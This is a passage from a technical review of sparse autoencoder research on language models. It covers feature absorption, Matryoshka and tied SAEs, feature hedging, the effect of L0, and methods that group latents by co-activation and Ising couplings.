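To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that show a few worked examples and then ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activation vector at the word whether the word starts with that letter. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

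For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out as matching the probe, but no SAE did as well as the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words starting with their letter. With a high L0, the latents caught more of these words but also fired more often on words starting with other letters.

In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S". It fires on most of them but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 also fires on variants such as "SHORT".

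Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction.

To check whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated the latents one at a time, setting each to zero, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085, the "short" latent, had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of its direction that lies along the "S" probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the information that "short" starts with "S" passes through the "S" component of the "short" latent. This is much stronger evidence of absorption than latent 6510 failing to activate, which could simply mean that its threshold is too high.

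Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a metric, the absorption rate:

1. Train a probe for each letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the latent that predicts the letter best, and add another only if it raises the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
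4. For each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating every latent. The effect is the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

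The researchers set these thresholds by inspecting the data but report that the exact values matter little. For instance, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work in step 5. The absorbing latent typically has an effect above 6, and all others are well below 0.5.

The metric probably underestimates absorption. It misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive, and it misses words on which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating anything at the word itself has little effect. Chanin and colleagues outline a variant that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. This variant works at every layer and can count partial absorption, but it doesn't show that the model uses the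 information.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, as the derivation predicts. The rates varied widely from letter to letter and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

Later benchmarks compare how much absorption occurs in different SAE designs. The scores in *AbsTopK* (2025) correspond to absorption rates of 0.24 for TopK and 0.25 for JumpReLU at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 3 of the much smaller Pythia-70M, the rates are 0.53 and 0.50. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard SAE test suite, finds that plain ReLU SAEs do worse on absorption than every other design it covers. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, widening the SAEs in that benchmark from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents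 made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka.

These scores deserve some caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits several SAEBench metrics, but the survey notes that absorption wasn't among them. The scores also come almost entirely from spelling, so they show that absorption is common for first letters but not how common it is for parents such as "day of the week" or "animal".

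### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the encoder to differ from the decoder, so one remedy is a tied SAE, in which each latent encodes and decodes along the same direction. A tied latent pointing along $a_i + a_j$ would also fire, with an activation of 0.71, whenever the parent occurred alone. In the running example, the parent occurs alone four times as often as the child occurs.

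In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tied SAEs recovered all four features correctly. They also recovered the features correctly when there were ten in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

The same researchers then trained tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and still found problematic patterns. Further toy experiments suggested a reason. A tied SAE still worked when it had more latents than there were features, but a language model probably has far more features than any SAE has latents. They therefore trained a tied SAE with 5 latents on 20 features and made two of the prominent features children of a weaker one that had no latent of its own. Each child's latent absorbed part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction. The negative components probably compensate for counting the parent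 twice when both children are present.

The researchers weren't sure whether to call this absorption, since there is no parent latent with a gap in it. The effect is similar for anyone grouping latents, because the two children share a component that belongs to neither. They noticed that such latents fire at several distinct strengths, weakly when only the parent is present and strongly when their own feature is. An extra penalty based on this pattern restored the correct latents in most of their toy cases, but they couldn't get it to work well on a language model, perhaps because the different strengths overlap there.

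Tying also has a drawback. Early SAEs for language models were tied, and Anthropic abandoned tying because separate encoders helped to tell similar features apart. A commenter on the toy-model post objects that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real models, and that the latents of untied SAEs are mostly interpretable and useful. An author replies that extra sparsity is no benefit if it comes from absorption. That is a fair answer for the toy cases, where the true features are known. In a language model, nobody knows how much of the extra sparsity comes from absorption and how much from better separation of similar features.

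### Matryoshka SAEs

The most successful remedy so far changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE whose first latents must also work as a smaller SAE without the rest. For a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

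where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. Their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 65,536 latents and use five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all of them.

The running example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is among the first 2,048 and the child's is not. On an input $a_i + a_j$, the smallest SAE makes a squared error of 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it is silent. Staying silent on these inputs adds 0.05 to the average loss but reduces the L1 term by only about 0.03 times the penalty weight, which is usually far below 1. The SAE computes each activation once and uses it at all five sizes, so the parent latent can't fire in the small SAE and stay silent in the large one.

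Bussmann and colleagues first show the effect on artificial data with a known tree of features, where parent latents stop firing when their children fire in an ordinary SAE but not in a Matryoshka SAE. They then study a small language model trained on children's stories, where a 300-latent SAE has a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents has separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but still has a general latent for female words with no such exceptions.

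On the first-letter task at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE has an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needs one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needs three.

However, at the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE explains 70% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE. Training with five sizes also takes about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues reduced the number of sizes to three, or gave more weight to the larger ones, the SAE disturbed the language model's predictions less but had more absorption. Using ten sizes reduced absorption slightly further, but the SAE preserved the model's predictions less well and its latents were harder to interpret.

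Matryoshka SAEs rank best on absorption in SAEBench, but they are often no better than other designs overall once L0 exceeds 200. On models that play chess and Othello, where the board state provides known features, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs over other SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one run to the next. Even so, the design has spread, and Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection that Chanin and colleagues studied, includes Matryoshka SAEs.

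A general latent without gaps may still not match the parent exactly. The researchers who studied tied SAEs also trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and two children. They hoped it would learn the parent alone, but it mixed in both children. In the running example, ignoring bias terms, the best single direction also tilts about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. The larger sizes in a Matryoshka loss may correct some of this tilt.

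A Matryoshka SAE could also produce a general latent where the network has no parent feature. If the network stored the days of the week on a circle, a small SAE would cover the circle with broad latents and a larger one would add narrow latents, which could look much like a parent with its children. The low absorption rate is good evidence that the gaps in first-letter latents come from the training loss, but weaker evidence that every general latent in a Matryoshka SAE corresponds to a general feature in the network.

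### When the same gap has another cause

The case for absorption is strong for first letters because the parent exists in the network, the model uses it, and a specific latent carries its direction where the general latent does not fire. The same evidence would be weaker for the days of the week. If the days lie on a circle centered away from the origin, they all share that offset, so the "Sunday" latent would contain a component common to all days. Ablating the latent could then remove the information that Sunday is a day, even if the SAE had only tiled the circle.

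The derivation also uses only how often the features occur, alone and together, and not what they mean. Suppose every "Sunday" in the training text came from a parish newsletter. The "Sunday" latent could then absorb the direction of a "parish newsletter" feature as easily as that of "day of the week", and the newsletter latent would not fire on "Sunday". By the definition that Chanin and colleagues use, "Sunday" would be a child of "parish newsletter". *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the related point that a parent latent firing whenever its child does is necessary but not sufficient for a true parent-child pair. In a different collection of documents, "Sunday" would also appear outside parish newsletters, whereas "short" starts with "S" in any text.

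## The view that the latents are separate features that occur together

According to the fourth explanation, many tied latents stand for features that the network represents separately but that appear in the same text. For example, "Sunday" and "parish newsletter" may have nothing in common except the documents in which both appear.

If activation vectors are sums of features, latents should often be active together. A token with 41 active latents, the average in the SAE that Li and colleagues study, has 820 co-active pairs. Most of these pairs could represent unrelated properties of the same text. Saying that latents share a curve or form a hierarchy is a further claim about the network, so it needs evidence beyond co-activation.

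### Three sources of co-activation

One reason features occur together is that every token has several properties at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of "Canada", whose activation vector may be a sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", all present whenever the word appears. "Country" is close to being a child of "noun", but "North America" and "starts with C" go together only because of how a few places are spelled. In a collection of texts about South America, "starts with C" would fire on "Chile" and "Colombia" instead.

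Topics also cause latents to occur together, because a text about one subject keeps returning to the same concepts, such as days in a timetable or plaintiffs in a court report. Some latents seem to take their meaning from the topic. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of latents in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to track "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one text, but "healthcare" and "press conference" in another.

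To test this, they steered the model along the directions of such latents and used another language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the strongest effects, the result was undecided in about 5% of cases or fewer when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A latent like this could co-activate with casino latents in one document and hospital latents in the next without having a lasting relation to either.

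The third source is density. Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which Sun and colleagues call dense, co-activate with many unrelated latents by chance. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A few line up with the direction in which activation vectors vary most, and these can easily be mistaken for parents of many other latents.

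Dense latents aren't just a training fault. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by dense latents from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on the result, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. The SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a single line because a latent's activation can't be negative. The partners should rarely fire together, even though they represent one variable. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

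### How the unit of counting changes the groups

Counting co-occurrence by token mostly picks up properties that share a token, while counting by longer stretches of text also picks up properties that share a topic. The "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents from the first section have a phi coefficient of −0.002 when counted by token. A million tokens make about 4,000 blocks of 256. If each latent fires in 500 of these blocks and both fire in 300 of them, the same firings give a phi of 0.54 when counted by block.

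Longer windows also make ordinary latents dense. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 92% of 256-token blocks. Real latents fire in bursts, which weakens the effect, but it still makes a frequent latent look associated with almost every other latent.

Li and colleagues counted how often latents fired in the same 256-token block across 50,000 documents from the Pile. They then grouped the latents with spectral clustering, which splits a network of pairwise similarities where the links are weak. When they used two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they used three, the prose latents split into a group for short texts and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. They checked the groupings on 10,000 documents by comparing the most active group in each block with the Pile's label for the document's origin.

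These groups look like genres, and it would be strange to call all the latents that fire on code a single curve or the children of a single parent. But the groups also share a geometry. When Li and colleagues clustered the same latents by decoder similarity alone, the clusters agreed with the firing groups 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. A classifier could also predict a latent's firing group from its decoder direction. These results show a real link, though not necessarily a strong one, and they count against the simplest form of this view, in which latents that share only a topic should have unrelated directions. Li and colleagues leave open why the structure forms.

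For some SAEs, co-activation can only be counted by document. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains SAEs on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts, with one vector for each abstract, so two latents can co-activate without responding to any of the same words. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop paper, uses co-activation in such SAEs to find "feature families", which it interprets as hierarchical clusters of related concepts. But separate latents for a topic and for concepts that often come up within it could produce much the same pattern.

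Li and colleagues used only one window, so their results don't show how the groups would change with another. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted by single tokens and found much smaller clusters, such as one for days of the week. But they also used a different clustering method and SAEs with different L0 values, so the unit of counting may not fully explain the difference.

### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B

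Clarke and colleagues recorded which latents fired on each token, using about two million tokens for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They drew a graph with latents as points and scores as links, and removed weak links until the largest connected cluster had at most 200 latents. They then collected text that activated each cluster and plotted the activity of its latents along a few main axes.

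In Gemma-2-2B, many of the strongest links came from the special token that opens every text, so the researchers left special tokens out of the count. Jaccard similarity also reduces the influence of dense latents, but it gives low scores to parent and child latents that fire at very different frequencies. The general day latent and the "Monday" latent from the first section score only 0.18, although the general latent fires nine out of ten times that the "Monday" latent does. These clusters may therefore miss many hierarchies.

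The researchers compared how often pairs of latents fired together with the rate expected if the latents were independent, which is the product of their firing rates. Many pairs fired together less often than this, and some more often. For GPT-2 Small, they repeated the comparison on SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents. Co-occurrence fell steadily as the SAEs got wider, and they saw a similar decline in Gemma-2-2B.

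Much of that fall follows from having more latents. If the number of active latents stayed the same, a dictionary 64 times as wide would reduce chance co-occurrence for an average pair about 4,000-fold. The more informative changes are that the excess over chance also became less common and the clusters shrank. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE has to combine a "red" latent with a "circle" latent, whereas a wide one has room for a single "red circle" latent. If they are right, some co-activation is due to a shortage of latents, and a wide SAE could hide a combination that the network really makes.

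Their examples fall into two types. In the compositional type, latents contribute different parts of a meaning. One cluster in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central latent, or hub, fires on all of these phrases, and others specialise in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents are both active, their relative strength varies with the amount, from "many of" to "almost all of".

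This cluster could fit all three views. The hub could be a parent with several children, or "some" and "all" could be separate features that the model combines. But Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as groups of features that "co-vary continuously", which fits the smooth change from "some" to "all" better than a set of on/off categories does. In an SAE with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, the categories in a similar cluster were more distinct, so at least part of the blending depends on the SAE.

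The day cluster in GPT-2 Small separates the explanations better. It has seven latents that each fire on one day and a hub latent that fires mainly on day names with no space before them. (GPT-2's tokenizer treats "Monday" with and without a leading space as different tokens.) The hub is a good example of mere co-occurrence, because the missing space is a separate property of the token from the day it names. The hub seems to be a second "Tuesday" latent when viewed alone. It isn't a parent, because it doesn't represent days in general.

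The days form a ring in the right order, as the manifold view predicts. Each day latent fires only on its own day, so the order presumably comes from the angles between decoder directions, not from co-activation. The day latents are in one cluster because each fires with the hub. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster for months, but without "May", whose latent fires with none of the others.

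Two more compositional clusters fit rival accounts. Five latents in GPT-2 Small fire on the random-looking strings at the end of social media links, and most of them respond to a particular part of the string. They resemble the latents that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so there is a strong case that the cluster is a manifold. In Gemma-2-2B, another cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". A latent for "one" exists and points in the direction of number words, but it rarely fires with the others, which Clarke and colleagues suspect is due to feature absorption.

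In the other type, several latents fire because a word is ambiguous. Five latents in GPT-2 Small distinguish uses of "how", including questions ("How did you guys meet?") and degree ("how difficult this issue is"). One or two latents dominate when the use is clear, but the activity spreads over more of them on a phrase like "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. A cluster in Gemma-2-2B does something similar for possessives, with latents for named people or groups, people in general, and things.

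The separate-features view explains these ambiguous cases well, since the model may represent both readings until later words show which is right. The manifold view can also explain them, because activity shifts gradually from one latent to the other. The two views differ on whether the points in between represent an intermediate meaning or uncertainty between two meanings. One test is to add words that remove the ambiguity, which should move the points to one end or the other if they represent only uncertainty.

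Clarke and colleagues looked through many clusters for interpretable ones, so these examples don't show how common each type is. They also found that clusters in Gemma-2-2B were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 Small.

### How a narrow SAE mixes correlated features

Separate features can also have latents that point in similar directions because of how the SAE was trained. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE is too narrow to give two correlated features their own latents, it mixes the features into one latent, an effect called feature hedging.

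In their simplest experiment, an SAE with a single latent learns from two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1. Feature $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs. The latent should represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$, but whether it does depends on how the two occur together.

| Relation | Rate of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Rate of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | Difference | $f_2$ in the trained latent |
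|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | None |
| $f_2$ implies $f_1$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Positive, about a quarter as much as $f_1$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Positive, unless the sparsity penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Negative |

A short calculation explains the pattern. The decoder adds a constant vector, its bias, to every reconstruction. Suppose that the latent fires with the same strength whenever $f_1$ is present. The squared error is then smallest if the bias contains $f_2$ at the rate at which it occurs without $f_1$, and the latent's decoder direction makes up the difference:

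$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

In the independent case, the bias learned $f_2$ with a strength of 0.2. When $f_2$ implies $f_1$, the trained latent contains slightly more of $f_2$ than the formula gives, because its encoder also responds to $f_2$ and the latent fires more strongly when both features are present.

A stronger sparsity penalty reduces mixing only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, a mixed latent also fires when $f_2$ occurs alone, which raises the penalty. When one feature implies the other, or the correlation is negative, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so a stronger penalty doesn't prevent it.

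Hedging and absorption can both put two features into one decoder direction, but they have different causes. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and needs a latent for each feature. In hedging, one feature has no latent of its own, and mixing it into the other feature's latent reduces the reconstruction error. Hedging therefore gets worse in narrower SAEs. Any correlation between the features is enough to cause it.

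Absorption and hedging differ most clearly in their effect on the parent's latent. Absorption changes only its encoder. Hedging tilts its encoder and decoder towards the child by about the same amount, so the latent fires a little more strongly when the child is present, whereas under absorption it stops firing.

This creates a problem for Matryoshka SAEs, whose smallest nested level is in effect a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues find that these SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Since the two errors push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, they tried to balance them by giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the latents nearly correct. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better on several benchmarks than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs,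 but the researchers don't expect one setting to suit every feature.

To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old direction should lose that part. They measured how much the old directions changed along the new ones, compared with a copy trained without the extra latents, and subtracted the change along random directions. Hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present with 65,536.

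In one case, a new latent came to fire on style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces such links. Chanin and colleagues interpret the two latents as parent and child, since "rel" can introduce other links too. They may be right, but correlation alone can produce the same loss, so the loss isn't evidence of a hierarchy.

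### How the wrong L0 has the same effect

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if it is allowed to use too few latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, for an average of two per input. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, but those four were not correlated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly.

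They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The latents for the four features each picked up a positive component of the fifth feature, or a negative one when the researchers made the correlations negative. In both cases, the four latents share a component, so their decoder directions have a positive cosine similarity with one another. Anyone comparing these directions would see a related group, although the four features are uncorrelated and perpendicular.

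An SAE that mixes features can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the correct directions. In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered it to 11, but one that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

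Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions as a guide. In the toy models, this similarity is lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200. The latents are also most useful for classifying text at roughly that L0. The minimum can be broad, so they trust the measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. They note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

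The SAE in which Li and colleagues found their document groups is one of these. It has an L0 of 41 and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also put the threshold near 200. Some of the similarity between decoder directions within a group could therefore come from mixing, if topics also make features correlate on individual tokens. A direct test would be to train SAEs on the same layer with an L0 near 200 and see whether the code latents still point in similar directions. If they do, the network itself probably represents features from the same topic in similar directions, and co-occurrence in the text would be only part of the explanation.

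## Can firing statistics tell the explanations apart?

Most methods for grouping latents start by counting how often latents fire together. These counts take little compute to collect and can separate some of the explanations, but a short calculation shows that they can't separate all of them.

Take the parent and child from the derivation of absorption, with the parent feature present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. Without absorption, both latents fire on every input that contains the child, and the phi coefficient is

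$$\phi = \frac{0.05 - 0.25 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx +0.40$$

With full absorption, the parent latent fires on only 20% of inputs and never together with the child latent:

$$\phi = \frac{0 - 0.20 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx -0.11$$

The network's features are the same in both cases, but the sign has flipped. The child latent's decoder direction now lies halfway between two perpendicular feature directions, so its cosine similarity with the parent latent's direction is 0.71.

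Suppose eight latents evenly divide a circle centred at the origin. Neighbouring latents never fire together, and their directions are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is also 0.71. Suppose also that inputs fall in one latent's stretch of the circle four times as often as in its neighbour's, so that the first fires on 20% of inputs and the second on 5%. All four cells of the count table then match those of the absorbed pair, so none of the measures from the first section can distinguish the two pairs. For both pairs, phi is −0.11, PMI is minus infinity, and both conditional probabilities are zero.

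Firing statistics are more informative when latents do fire together. If twenty evenly spaced latents each respond to a quarter of the circle, two neighbours share 72 of their 90 degrees, so each fires on about 80% of the other's firings. Without absorption, the parent fires on all of the child's firings, but the child fires on only 20% of the parent's. This asymmetry helps distinguish a hierarchy from a manifold only if the manifold's tiles have similar widths. A tile that covers 90 degrees of the circle and a narrower one that covers 18 degrees inside it fire on 25% and 5% of the points, which gives the same 100% and 20% overlaps. Separate features can also overlap almost completely. *Tree SAE* reports a latent that fires on 98% of the firings of another with an unrelated meaning.

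A child latent can also absorb most of its parent's direction without changing the firing counts, because the parent latent keeps firing, though more and more weakly, until absorption is complete. Phi stays at +0.40 until that point, then drops to −0.11. Activation strengths would reveal the absorption earlier. In the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when both features were present at full strength. If it did so on every child input, the ordinary correlation between the two latents' activations would be almost exactly zero, while phi would still be +0.40.

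Whole groups are easier to tell apart than pairs. With the twenty overlapping tiles, the share of firings that two tiles have in common falls from 80% to 60%, 40%, 20% and then zero as the tiles get further apart. A parent with mutually exclusive children gives a star, in which each child fires with the general parent latent but never with another child. If a topic brings several features together, every pair fires together more often than chance. Groups in which no two latents fire together are hard to tell apart.

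Many methods would not assemble such a group. *ISBC* (2026), which turns text embeddings into sparse codes of on/off units, links two units only if their PMI is positive. In one of its graphs, 43 pairs determine the groups, and the 77 pairs with a negative phi appear only as an overlay. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) trains SAEs on models of gene activity in single cells and keeps only links whose PMI passes a significance threshold. In graphs like these, seven mutually exclusive day latents have no links to one another. They are grouped together only if some other latent fires with each of them, as the hub latent did in Clarke and colleagues' day cluster.

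### An Ising model of which latents fire

The method that Bhalla and colleagues use to group latents is meant to handle exclusion as well as joint firing. It borrows the Ising model from physics, which describes small magnets that point up or down and influence their neighbours. Neuroscientists have long used the same model for neurons that fire or stay silent. Applied to an SAE, the method has five steps:

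1. Reduce each latent to its on/off state, with $s_i = +1$ if latent $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't.
2. Describe the probability of each firing pattern by

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

3. Find the fields $h_i$ and couplings $J_{ij}$ that fit the observed patterns best.
4. Divide the latents into groups with strong couplings inside them, ignoring the couplings' signs.
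5. Keep the groups whose activations vary mainly along a few directions.

The field $h_i$ sets how readily latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between two latents. If all the other latents are held fixed, switching latent $j$ on changes the log-odds that latent $i$ fires by $4J_{ij}$. A latent that fires almost everywhere therefore gets a large field but weak couplings. If two latents fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, the coupling between them is zero.

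For just two latents, the coupling comes straight from the count table:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4} \ln \frac{m_{11}\, m_{00}}{m_{10}\, m_{01}}$$

The general day latent and the "Monday" latent from the first section have a coupling of about 1.75 by this formula. If the "Monday" latent never fired without the general one, $m_{01}$ would be zero and the coupling infinite. If the two never fired together, the coupling would be minus infinity. Bhalla and colleagues add a regularisation term to the fit, which limits the size of such values. The size of a very strong coupling therefore depends on the regularisation and the amount of data as well as on the latents.

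Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible firing pattern, and an SAE with 512 latents has $2^{512}$ of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the full probability with the probability of each latent given all the others. This still takes a lot of computation for a large dictionary, since 32,768 latents have about 537 million possible couplings. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, mention the extra computation as a drawback of regrouping latents after training.

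The method groups latents with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups whose internal links are stronger than the latents' total link strengths would predict. Because it uses the absolute values of the couplings, latents that exclude each other can join the same group just as easily as latents that fire together. The number of groups depends partly on the algorithm's settings. *ISBC* uses a close relative of Louvain with an adjustable resolution, and the same graph splits into two, three or four groups as the resolution rises from 0.5 to 2.

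Only the last step checks for low-dimensional structure. Bhalla and colleagues run a principal component analysis on each group's activations and look for a spectral gap, a sharp drop in variance after the first few components.

An intact hierarchy can pass this check more easily than a cleanly shattered circle. Suppose seven day latents fire one at a time, equally often and equally strongly. Their activations vary almost equally in all seven directions, so there is no gap, even if the latents tile a perfect circle. Now add a general day latent that fires with each of them. On ordinary text, where most tokens don't mention a day, the first component has about eight times the variance of each of the next six. Analyzing the decoded vectors might be a better test, because they do lie near a plane if the latents tile a circle.

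### What the signs of the couplings mean

Bhalla and colleagues also use the couplings to tell how an SAE represents a manifold. They define the signed cohesion of a group $G$ as the average sign of its couplings:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{2}{|G|\,(|G|-1)} \sum_{a<b} \operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

It runs from −1, where the latents in every pair exclude each other, to +1, where the latents in every pair fire together. A group counts as capture if $\rho$ is at least some threshold $\tau$ and the number of latents is close to the manifold's embedding dimension. With many more latents than that, it counts as shattering if $\rho$ is at most $-\tau$, and as dilution if $\rho$ lies in between. The definition does not specify a value for $\tau$.

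These categories assume that the group represents a manifold. The table applies the same formula to idealised groups from all the explanations. A pair is positive if the two latents fire together more often than chance, and negative if they never do.

| Group | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|
| Two latents that are both active all along a curve | +1 |
| Seven latents that divide the circle of days between them | −1 |
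| Twenty latents that each respond to a quarter of the circle | −0.16 |
| A general day latent and seven day latents, no absorption | −0.50 |
| The same eight latents, with the parent absorbed on "Sunday" | −0.57 |
| Seven day latents that have all absorbed the parent | −1 |
| Twenty-six first-letter latents, one for each letter | −1 |
| Three separate features that one topic brings together | +1 |

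The first-letter latents show most clearly how firing statistics can mislead. They form a large group, and every pair is mutually exclusive because a word has only one first letter. They therefore meet the definition of a shattered manifold, although nothing lies between "L" and "M". Latents that tile a manifold would exclude each other, but so would latents for any set of alternatives, whether or not they share a parent.

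The intact hierarchy, at −0.50, counts as shattering if the threshold is 0.5 or lower and as dilution otherwise. The topic group looks like three latents capturing a three-dimensional manifold. The size condition might rule out some of these groups, but applying it requires the embedding dimension, which is known in artificial data but has to be estimated in a language model, usually from the same group the researcher is trying to classify.

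### The test on artificial manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on activation vectors that they built from 48 known manifolds: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same average size. Each sample was the sum of points on four manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, with $k$ from 3 to 25.

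When $k$ was roughly 8 to 16, the couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true manifolds. At lower values, the same latents served several manifolds and the blocks were weak. At higher values, each manifold had so many latents that its block broke into pieces. A few latents reconstructed a manifold best when $k$ was near 4, so the grouping still worked at values where reconstruction from a few latents had started to fail. Bhalla and colleagues decoded the recovered groups separately and got recognisable versions of all eight shapes, without specifying the shapes in advance.

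This is good evidence that the method can group the latents of one manifold, but not that it can recognise a manifold, because the benchmark contains only manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues chose the four manifolds for each sample, and the position on each, uniformly at random. No manifold occurs only when another one does, and no topic makes two of them occur together. Any given pair appears together in 0.53% of samples, slightly less than the 0.69% expected if they were independent. So if two latents are strongly coupled in these data, a shared manifold is nearly always the explanation.

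The benchmark's space is also less crowded than a language model's. If each line segment takes up one dimension, the 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions, and the space has 128. The random orientations make the manifolds overlap, but they aren't in superposition by the paper's criterion, which is that the manifolds together need more dimensions than the space has.

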